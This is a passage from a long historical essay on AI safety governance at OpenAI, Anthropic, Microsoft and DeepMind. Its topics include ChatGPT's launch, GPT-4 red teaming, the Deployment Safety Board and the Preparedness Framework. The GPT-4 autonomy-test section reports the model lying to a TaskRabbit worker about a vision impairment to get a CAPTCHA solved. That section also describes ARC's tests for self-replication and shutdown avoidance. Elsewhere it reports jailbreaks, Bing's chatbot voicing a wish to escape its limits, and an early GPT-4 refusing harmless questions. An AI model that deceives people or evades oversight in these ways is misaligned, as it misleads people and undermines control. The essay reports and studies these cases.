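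Dario Amodei used his influence at OpenAI to steer the company towards larger models, partly for safety's sake, so the claim that he used it to make the company more careful is only half true. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. One account credits the paper with turning OpenAI's research towards large language models. He later won the argument over how large to make GPT-3.

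He also got his way on personnel decisions. He kept Brockman off the language project and got his promotion, and his threat to leave in 2018 won him at least a promise about who would run the company. His ally Clark kept West from using GPT-3. Only Clark's success directly limited who could use a model, and OpenAI lost almost nothing by refusing one celebrity.

Amodei lost the disputes over the Microsoft contract and the veto and, if his account is right, the one over the customer list. In each case he asked Altman to accept a limit on what the company could sell, or to whom. The evidence therefore fits a narrower conclusion than the pessimists': Amodei had a great deal of influence over what OpenAI built, and much less over the terms on which it did business. This conclusion rests on a handful of disputes, known mostly through people who took his side, and could easily change if Altman's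 emails from those years came out.

Amodei's departure does not prove that he had failed completely, because he also had an exceptionally good alternative. He could take co-founders who knew how to build GPT-3, and investors were likely to be interested. A safety researcher without that option might have found the same terms tolerable and stayed. Few chief executives would also accept demands as large as letting a subordinate block every product launch and go over their heads to the board. The refusal therefore shows that OpenAI's safety team had no formal authority in 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of how often executives took the team's advice.

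Later events weaken the claim that less senior staff can do nothing. The alignment team continued under Leike, who was not a vice president, and a year later its InstructGPT models became the default for OpenAI's customers. The team's training method produced models that people preferred to use, so it did not have to win an argument against the company's commercial interests. Pessimists can reply that this supports their case, because it shows that safety staff succeed when safety happens to sell. I think they are right about that, but it is still a real form of influence, and the original argument implies there should be hardly any.

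The departures also left OpenAI's remaining safety staff with fewer allies and less bargaining power, since most of the company's senior safety advocates had left in the same winter. OpenAI no longer employed the one group that could have seriously harmed it by resigning together. Any weakness of its safety staff after 2021 may therefore be partly a result of the departures, and cannot simply be counted as a reason for them.

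### What each side could show by the end of 2023

Those who stayed at OpenAI produced the more visible technical results. InstructGPT put RLHF into a widely used product, and research on critiques, step-by-step marking and weak supervisors followed. Brundage, Leike and others helped set and enforce the rules for using GPT-3.

Some of the credit for InstructGPT belongs to people who had left OpenAI. Its long beta test means the work was under way at about the time Christiano left, and he and Askell both co-wrote the paper. Leike's arrival was not a clear gain for AI safety as a whole, since he had been doing similar research at DeepMind.

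The people who stayed at OpenAI had less success in getting resources. The Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it, and few people at the top could have fought for it. Brundage and Leike could advise and make research useful, but neither had obtained the power to stop a launch, which Amodei had asked for in 2020.

Those who left had that power because they ran Anthropic. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause training if those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google followed in 2024. Anthropic could change its own policy, though, and no outside body could hold the company to it.

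Anthropic's researchers had also developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, so that people need to label fewer harmful answers. Some of this work, and some of Olah's interpretability research, would probably have happened at OpenAI if the same people had stayed, but at Anthropic they had the advantage that nobody above them could move them to other work.

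The drawback of the departures was that they added another company to the race to build powerful AI. 龙 reports that Amodei's founding plan described a laboratory of about 50 people and put the cost of building AGI at around $10 billion. By the summer of 2023, Anthropic had about 160 employees and sold a chatbot, Claude, that competed with ChatGPT. 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* puts the company's value at about $1.27 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026.

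The new rival affected OpenAI's behaviour within two years. According to four people quoted in a Reuters story, also published as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Altman heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to speed up their own. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. A company cannot build such a product from nothing in two weeks, so Anthropic may have advanced the launch by only weeks or months. But even a small speed-up was the opposite of what Anthropic's founders had wanted from OpenAI, which they had thought too eager to sell when they left.

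ARC had less effect on this race because it sold nothing. Its evaluations team tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it. Christiano could therefore examine OpenAI's models from outside the company, but only when OpenAI gave his staff access.

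## Codex, DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT: OpenAI's release decisions of 2021 and 2022

In the two years after Amodei's group left, OpenAI released Codex, which writes computer code; DALL·E 2, which makes pictures; and ChatGPT, which holds conversations. Codex was open to everyone after about a year and DALL·E 2 after about six months. Anyone in a supported country could use ChatGPT from its first day.

| System | First limited access | Open to the public | Risk analysis published |
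|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, in GitHub Copilot | June 2021 | June 2022 | A long section of the research paper |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | A separate document |
| ChatGPT | Private testers only | November 2022 | A short list of limitations |

### Codex

Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public computer code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported that it solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, gave a limited group of programmers a version called Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program. In August 2021 OpenAI also began a private test of Codex through its API.

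Leike, Brundage, other policy researchers and Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialised in safety-critical systems, helped write the Codex paper. Its risk analysis described a clear alignment failure. If the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even when the prompt also asked for correct code, because it had learned to continue a file in the same style. The problem was worse in larger models. Codex also often chose insecure settings when asked to create encryption keys. The researchers worried that beginners would trust it too much, but they did not think it yet made malware much easier to write.

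They suggested reviewing users, restricting some uses and monitoring the rest, much as OpenAI already did with GPT-3. It is unclear whether their analysis affected how long Copilot stayed in limited preview. GitHub also had a commercial reason to wait, because it was improving a product it planned to charge for.

### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI had let scholars look for bias in GPT-3 while customers were already using it. Sandhini Agarwal of the policy team conceded in an interview that this practice might have to change, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Outside experts started looking for harmful uses of DALL·E 2 in February 2022, two months before its first preview.

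Policy researchers, including Brundage, wrote the public document on DALL·E 2's risks. They described how people could use the model for harassment and disinformation, and showed that it reproduced stereotypes. For example, requests for a lawyer mostly produced images of white men. They also warned that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

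OpenAI filtered most explicit sexual and violent images out of DALL·E 2's training data, blocked some prompts and tried to prevent realistic pictures of real people. The filter removed a larger share of images of women than of men, so the researchers had to correct the imbalance.

OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 in steps, starting with a small group of trusted users. In its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), it said it would add up to 1,000 people a week from May. On July 20 it announced that it would invite a million people from the waiting list over the following weeks, and on September 28 it removed the waiting list.

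In *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a former employee says OpenAI abandoned its limits as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI launched rival products. OpenAI replied that it had widened access only after careful testing made it confident in its safeguards. The dates partly support both accounts. OpenAI had started adding users before either rival opened to the public. But at 1,000 a week it would have added only about 9,000 people between mid-May and July 20, and the jump to a million came eight days after Midjourney opened. Stability AI published its model in August, five weeks before OpenAI ended the waiting list.

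Kevin Roose reported in a *New York Times* column, reproduced in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023), that several executives, including Altman, also found the safeguards themselves heavy-handed and paternalistic. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion.

### Two weeks to launch a chatbot

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a 2021 project in which a model searched the web to answer questions. Its developers connected a similar chat window to GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3. Early testers were unsure what to talk to it about, so the team tried building expert chatbots for particular professions but, according to Kahn, lacked the right data. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman later told Forbes, as quoted by Willison. By autumn 2022, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot.

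In mid-November 2022, an executive told staff to release ChatGPT within two weeks. OpenAI had previously planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots. Roose's sources said that some executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot first and also hoped to use feedback on an old model to improve GPT-4. Anthropic was apparently one of those rivals, since Altman had reportedly heard about its chatbot that month.

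Team members who spoke on the record gave a slightly different account in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or polish the product, especially after Meta withdrew its science model Galactica for making up research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on RLHF, cast the deciding vote for an early release. Altman agreed, and both thought it important to get AI to the public quickly.

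These reasons are compatible, but employees speaking publicly would rather talk about learning from users than about beating a competitor. OpenAI also needed money and was raising a large sum at the time. Documents seen by Kahn projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

None of these accounts mentions anyone who argued for a delay on safety grounds.

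### Testing, and what the safety staff said

*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) is the fullest account from safety staff. It is a set of interviews for *MIT Technology Review* with Leike, Schulman, Agarwal and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project. Fedus said the team started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, adding some conversations to the training data. Human raters rewarded ChatGPT for asking questions when a request was unclear, admitting that it was an AI and refusing some requests.

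Before the launch, OpenAI staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, and trusted users got early access. According to The Verge, most of the system was ready two weeks before release, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses, so the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and focused on red teaming. OpenAI also used an automatic filter to block some unsafe text or warn users about it.

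Agarwal said the team did not regard ChatGPT as "a completely new risk", because GPT-3.5 was already in use and also produced the unwanted outputs they found in ChatGPT. She said "it felt fine" for a research preview. Schulman said the team had been most worried about ChatGPT inventing facts. The team released it after limited tests suggested that it was slightly more accurate and safer than the models already available.

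Under this standard, as in the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one. A new model could pass if it was no worse, even if far more people would use it. Developers had been paying to use GPT-3.5 through an API, while ChatGPT was free and required no programming.

Soon after the launch, users found jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Some got ChatGPT to write code for stealing credit card numbers. Leike told Heaven that the team had known jailbreaks were possible, but that the real safety problems were hard to predict before people started using a system. "ChatGPT fails a lot," he said, and he admitted that the team did not understand why the chatbot had become so popular. Two weeks after the interviews appeared, he asked on Twitter whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy when nobody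 understood how they worked.

All four were interviewed afterwards about their employer's most successful product, so they may have left out earlier doubts. Other safety staff never had a chance to raise doubts. *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2023), reported that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice that ChatGPT had launched.

### The board learns from Twitter

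OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company and could dismiss the chief executive, formal authority that the safety staff lacked. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was a director when ChatGPT launched, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of the launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to Fortune (2024). Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, so she must have meant the other members.

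Toner repeated this under oath in a deposition shown at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that this was the first concern about Altman that Zilis had raised internally. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) noted. But Toner, who had no such tie to Musk, had given the same account two years earlier.

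Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, responded for OpenAI in *The Economist*. They wrote that ChatGPT had been a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought the launch worth reporting to the board, but it does not contradict Toner. At the trial, Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The court dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not settle who told the board what.

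Advance notice might not have changed the outcome. An honest briefing in mid-November would have described ChatGPT as a small research preview of an existing model, and the directors' alarm came after it had become a sensation. But the directors had not heard about the launch beforehand, so they could not ask about it. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that the non-profit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

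### Did anyone overrule the safety staff?

On one reading, hardly anyone thought that ChatGPT, a chat window for an existing model, was a major step. Most employees who answered an internal poll expected between 10,000 and 50,000 users, according to The Verge. ChatGPT had a million within five days and more than 30 million within two months. The poor response from early testers and the casual attitude of the safety staff both fit this reading.

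On the other reading, OpenAI had no procedure for considering how a launch would affect competitors. Its tests covered what ChatGPT might say to a user. None of the accounts of the launch mentions a forecast of how Google or investors would react, or a review by the Deployment Safety Board, the joint committee that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to examine models before release. Google soon declared a "code red" and sped up work on its own AI products.

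The policy team had named this risk seven months earlier, in its document on DALL·E 2, so OpenAI knew of the danger but apparently gave nobody the job of checking for it before each launch. DALL·E 2 was also evidence that a free, easy-to-use product could spread much faster than staff expected ChatGPT to spread. By late September 2022, DALL·E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, at least 30 times as many as most of the staff polled predicted for ChatGPT two months later.

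The first reading is probably right about why safety staff did not object. That does not excuse the lack of a procedure, because companies need formal reviews most when everyone involved thinks a launch is routine. A review based on the staff's own forecasts would probably still have approved ChatGPT, so reviewers would have needed to consider what would happen if those forecasts were badly wrong.

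OpenAI can also argue that releasing a weaker chatbot first was the cautious choice. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Kahn that advanced AI would shock society more if people had no early experience of it. Under OpenAI's original plan, the public might have met GPT-4 without that experience. The decision brought OpenAI's first popular chatbot forward by about three and a half months, judging by GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023. That is a modest speed-up, though rivals started to react during those months.

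### The chatbot Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic, by contrast, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, the company said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner praised Anthropic in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises believable. They argued that Anthropic had shown it was willing to give up early sales to avoid adding to the hype around AI. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged at other companies. Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and it angered Altman.

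Anthropic gave this explanation after the event, and it suited the company's image as the careful one. Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product. But its researchers had described a working chat assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, so it had something to hold back. Its founders also ran the company, so they didn't have to persuade anyone above them.

Anthropic's restraint did little to slow the race. It kept the company's chatbot off the market for about a year, but news of the chatbot apparently helped persuade OpenAI to release its own. OpenAI did not know how long Anthropic would wait, so the delay could not reassure it. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had less to gain from waiting, and it launched Claude on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

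## GPT-4, Bing and the Deployment Safety Board, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT. It spent most of the time until GPT-4's release on March 14, 2023, on tests and safety training. GPT-4 was also subject to review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. But Microsoft twice gave members of the public access to versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it, the first time without waiting for the board's review.

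### Fifty outside testers

As soon as training ended, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model. More than 50 took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. They tested early versions and reported what they found. OpenAI's staff then changed the model or the filters around it, and the experts tested it again. The staff attacked the release version themselves on March 10, four days before the launch.

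The testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work, and most of those who spoke to Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, earned about $100 an hour. Fifty testers on those terms would work 500 to 2,000 hours in total and cost $50,000 to $200,000. Even 2,000 hours is only about one person's working year, divided among more than a dozen subjects.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got the most alarming result. When he connected GPT-4 to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI published a milder demonstration, in which GPT-4 used similar tools to find chemicals for sale that were related to a leukaemia drug. When the tester ordered one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the parcel came to the tester's home.

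Testers who studied other weapons risks were calmer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours of research compared with a search engine, and that this would mostly help people without scientific training. It also reported that many answers were too vague to use and that longer ones contained more errors. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who tested the model for about 10 hours, said, "I didn't think it was that scary" (Gaulkin 2023, *What happened when WMD experts tried*). Gaulkin noted that nobody had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods, so the hours saved are mostly the testers' impression.

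### The test for autonomy

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) examined a more speculative danger, that a model might copy itself to other computers, acquire money and avoid being shut down. In this early dangerous-capability evaluation, ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then gave it tasks that a system trying to survive on its own might need to do, such as setting up another language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people for small jobs.

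In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted GPT-4 to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

ARC found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself, which was a much harder task than deceiving one worker. But ARC had tested only early versions and could not train them further for the task, which might have improved their performance. The released version could also handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. ARC said it would need to test the final model, with its own additional training, before it could judge reliably. OpenAI released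 GPT-4 without that second test. ARC's tentative conclusion seems to have been right, but OpenAI was relying on a result for a somewhat weaker model than the one it sold.

### What changed before release

OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4, an early one trained only to follow instructions and the one it released. The early version suggested ways to kill many people with only a dollar, explained how to launder money without detection, and recommended websites selling unlicensed guns. The released version refused all these requests.

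Most of the change came from RLHF, with contractors now rewarding refusals of certain requests. In the early version this had made the model refuse harmless questions too, so OpenAI added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a set of written rules to classify each answer, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, an answer with banned content or a safe answer. The model in training earned reward for refusing requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, and trained GPT-4 to answer those.

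OpenAI acknowledged related work by Amelia Glaese, who worked on DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot, and by Ethan Perez, whose DeepMind project had used one language model to attack another. The acknowledgement is good evidence that OpenAI, a competitor, was using ideas close to those of DeepMind's safety researchers within about a year.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for banned content. It also scored 19 percentage points higher at avoiding invented facts in general, and 29 points higher when it had to rely only on information in the prompt. Because GPT-3.5 was an older, less capable model, some of these gains may not have come from safety training. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after, so by this measure the alignment tax (the loss of general ability from such training) that had worried the InstructGPT team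 had almost disappeared.

In an example that OpenAI chose itself, the released version still supplied an antisemitic statement when asked for one in words that Twitter would not remove. Jailbreaks also still worked. OpenAI admitted that it had built and tested its safeguards mostly in English and from an American point of view.

### What the testers thought

Many of the testers thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon praised OpenAI's success in removing openly toxic text, and Kahn found that the model's answers on security became much safer during the tests.

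Other testers found problems that remained after the changes. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, saw overt stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions, and found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, also received prejudiced answers. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of testers had probably influenced which risks they noticed.

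The testers worried most about what would happen when OpenAI connected GPT-4 to other software. The company soon did this through plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services to book travel or order groceries. Dan Hendrycks, one of the testers, told Murgia that much more robust tests should come before giving AI "the power of the internet". OpenAI replied that it had tested the plug-ins before launching them. Heather Frase of Georgetown University argued that testing had to continue after release because systems behave differently in real use. She also proposed a public register of incidents.

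John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had not been a tester, told Gaulkin that he knew of no other company that had published so much about the dangers of a particular model. He also warned that testing inside a company creates pressure to "shove things under the rug". The testers could recommend changes, but OpenAI decided which to make and when the model was ready.

### The Deployment Safety Board

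OpenAI and Microsoft set up the DSB's procedures in 2021, and Microsoft described them in a 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Their teams then documented the model's risks and how they had measured and addressed them, including any red teaming or outside tests. The board also looked for capabilities that nobody had yet noticed. GPT-4 was one of several models that went through this process.

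The public record is much less clear about the board's membership and powers. Microsoft described what the board examined but did not mention a vote or a right to block a release. People often refer to the board's decisions as "approval", which suggests that a model was not supposed to be released without it. It is unknown whether the board could have blocked a release that executives of both companies wanted.

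After the joint review, Microsoft did its own review of the finished product rather than the model alone. This made sense because a search engine can add filters and links to sources that the model lacks. It also meant that OpenAI did not control the last check before a Microsoft launch.

### The trial in India

In November 2022, some people in India were already talking to a chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that called itself Sydney. Few people elsewhere noticed until February 2023, when Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that users had complained in November about the same sort of behaviour that was now making headlines in the United States.

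Microsoft changed its account of the India tests. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may well be true, but it does not identify the model Indian users were talking to two years later. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, later told the *New York Times* that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. The company then confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

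Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that Microsoft had released the model in India before the DSB had reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She thought the risk from this model was low but that skipping the review set a bad precedent.

That judgement seems fair. GPT-4 was still being tested for its most dangerous abilities at the time, but a chatbot insulting a few users is a small harm. The trial matters more as a test of the board. The companies had created the DSB for situations like this, when a new model was about to appear in a product for the first time. Microsoft had helped write the rules but went ahead without the board. No public account mentions a penalty or a change to the rules as a result.

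OpenAI's directors also heard about the trial indirectly, if at all. A later Windows Central article reports that Altman attended a meeting where he could have told them but did not, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. It isn't clear how much Altman knew then.

### Bing's launch

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft announced a new Bing with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released its own version. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go slowly, because it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange answers.

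Microsoft described several rounds of red teaming, some with OpenAI, and also asked people to use the chatbot in ordinary ways to see what went wrong. It gave the model written instructions about how to behave, filtered its answers and linked them to sources. At first, only a limited group of people could use it.

Within days the chatbot was insulting and arguing with users. It told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that it wanted to escape the limits of its search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married (Fortune, 2023). Roose wrote that the two-hour conversation had left him "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five turns because the chatbot behaved worst in long ones.

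That limit was simple and could have been in place from the start. A smaller preview in India had already drawn complaints about similar problems, and Microsoft also had warnings from OpenAI's advice and its own tests. The later limited preview arguably did its job by exposing the fault before most people had access, but it was hardly a controlled experiment, since it reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

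OpenAI's staff were still improving GPT-4's refusals when Microsoft put another version of the model into Bing. OpenAI's careful work on its own version did not protect the public from Microsoft's. In early 2023 OpenAI seems to have been able to do little more than advise Microsoft, its largest investor.

### Microsoft's own reviewers

Microsoft had several bodies that should have examined such a product. In 2017 it set up the Aether committee, whose researchers, engineers and lawyers advised senior executives on AI ethics. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, wrote the company's rules and reviewed "sensitive uses", meaning projects that could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, injure someone or threaten human rights.

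Difficult cases could go up to a Responsible AI Council, chaired by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president for AI. Its chairs were senior enough for the council to stop a launch. But Scott was responsible both for getting AI into Microsoft's products and for judging whether they were fit to release.

In March 2023, a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft closed a separate team called ethics and society, which had helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles to particular products. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. The closure was part of a much larger round of layoffs. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company.

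The closure is weak evidence about Bing, because nobody has shown that a larger team would have delayed the launch. It does suggest what Microsoft considered essential, since the company kept the people who wrote rules and reviewed cases but cut the specialists who worked beside the engineers, just as it was putting a new kind of model into many of its products.

### Murati's testimony

The best evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated the DSB is testimony from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer until 2024. In a video deposition shown at the Musk trial on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new GPT model did not need to go before the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

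Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the board anyway, according to a summary by AI Directory.

This implies that by then a model needed either a review or an exemption. But the safeguard worked only because Murati doubted what Altman told her and was senior enough to check with the general counsel. A junior researcher would probably have believed Altman, or would have found it hard to check. Murati's evidence doesn't show whether the review changed anything about the model.

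Other witnesses connected the reviews to the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, testified about their decision. According to TechCrunch, the release in India was one of the warning signs that led to it. The directors could have overruled Altman on a release only if they had known about it, and, as with ChatGPT's launch, they lacked that information. This was a different failure from the one Murati described.

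OpenAI mainly argued that Musk had sued to damage a competitor to his own AI company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Its lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk's lawyers questioned Altman about the criticisms by Murati, Toner and Sutskever, and he maintained that he was honest, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

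The best evidence for the defence came from Murati herself. She said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. According to Khaleej Times, she had pressed the directors in 2023 to justify his removal more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. She complained that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. On this view, the exemption was another example of Altman's chaotic management, and is weak evidence of whether he cared about safety.

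That is a reasonable defence of Altman's motives. He may have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati now runs a rival AI company. But Murati wanted to keep Altman in his job, which makes her a more credible witness against him on this point, and a review process can fail through bad management as easily as through bad faith. Musk's motives and the quality of xAI's safety work don't affect whether Altman told Murati the truth.

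### Delay, modification and veto

Safety reviewers can change a model before its release, delay the release or stop it. The changes to GPT-4 are well documented. Testers found specific dangers, and the released version refused requests that the early one had answered. Some of this would have happened without a safety team, since few businesses want a chatbot that writes threats, but much of the work on chemistry, weapons and autonomy had little immediate commercial value.

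Safety work probably delayed GPT-4's launch, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because it worried about speeding up a race between AI companies. It would have needed some of that time anyway, because even expert testers struggled to use the raw model. Training it to follow instructions and invent fewer facts also made it a better product. The launch came roughly when OpenAI had planned it the previous autumn.

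There is clearer evidence of a delay that OpenAI considered but did not choose. It recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests to estimate how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra wait. It called the forecasting method experimental and said that, judging from recent experience, a quiet launch may not help much when a product is new and easy to use, a description that fits ChatGPT.

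Asking the forecasters was an improvement on ChatGPT's launch, for which no such forecast is known, but their answer did not bind anyone. OpenAI published their view in the documents that accompanied the release, but did not explain why the benefits of launching in March outweighed their concerns.

No public source records the DSB refusing a model, and in India it did not get the chance to. Murati's intervention secured a review but did not block a release. The DSB could have stopped a model without outsiders hearing of it, since a company might keep a refusal secret. But the former employees and directors who testified in 2026 had good reason to mention a veto if they knew of one, at least when OpenAI's lawyers were questioning them.

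### The Preparedness Framework

In December 2023, a month after Altman returned as chief executive, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out in advance how it would handle dangerous capabilities. The framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical for each risk. It could release a model only if every rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place. It could continue developing a model only if every rating was high or lower.

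A preparedness team would run the tests. A Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company would then assess the results and make recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI (2025) still described the group's role in much the same way. The chief executive or a delegate would make the decision. The board of directors could reverse it and would automatically receive the relevant documents.

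| Role | Who held it in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Testing the model | Preparedness team |
| Advising on risks and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group |
| Deciding | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Reversing the decision | Board of directors |

The thresholds were an advance on the GPT-4 launch because they committed OpenAI to a response before anyone knew the test scores. The rules forbade the release of a model still rated high after safeguards, so executives who wanted to release one would have to change its rating, add safeguards or break a public promise. But the people with the most expertise still only advised. The executive who wanted to launch a product would also make the final decision on whether it had passed, unless the board stepped in.

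The board's power was also weaker than it looked. The directors who removed Altman in November had reinstated him within days, after most of the staff and Microsoft took his side, and several of them had left. A new board might well hesitate to overrule him on a launch. The promise of documents did at least address the directors' lack of information.

OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o in spring 2024 shows how the new system worked. The preparedness team saw that time would be tight, so in April it agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI also rehearsed the tests before the final model was ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a company representative said in an article published by the Sun Journal. This was a sensible way to protect a launch date, but it also shows that the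 team fitted its tests around that date, whereas OpenAI had allowed about six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI later strengthened the board's role. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which at first included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent and that its chair would be Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon researcher known for his work on robustness. Altman was no longer a member. According to Fortune (2024), the committee could now delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. Amodei had demanded a similar power for the safety team four years earlier, but OpenAI gave it to directors instead of the staff who tested the models.

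## Ethics boards and release reviews at DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would control their technology before Google bought the company in 2014. That was seven years before OpenAI and Microsoft set up the Deployment Safety Board. In the decade after the acquisition, DeepMind and Google created at least eight boards, units and committees to oversee their AI work. Only the earliest reportedly had legal power over Google, and that power applied to a technology that did not exist yet.

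| Started | Body | Members | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Ethics Board | Secret, reportedly including DeepMind's founders | Control of any AGI that DeepMind built |
| 2016 | DeepMind Health's independent reviewers | Nine outsiders | Investigate and publish |
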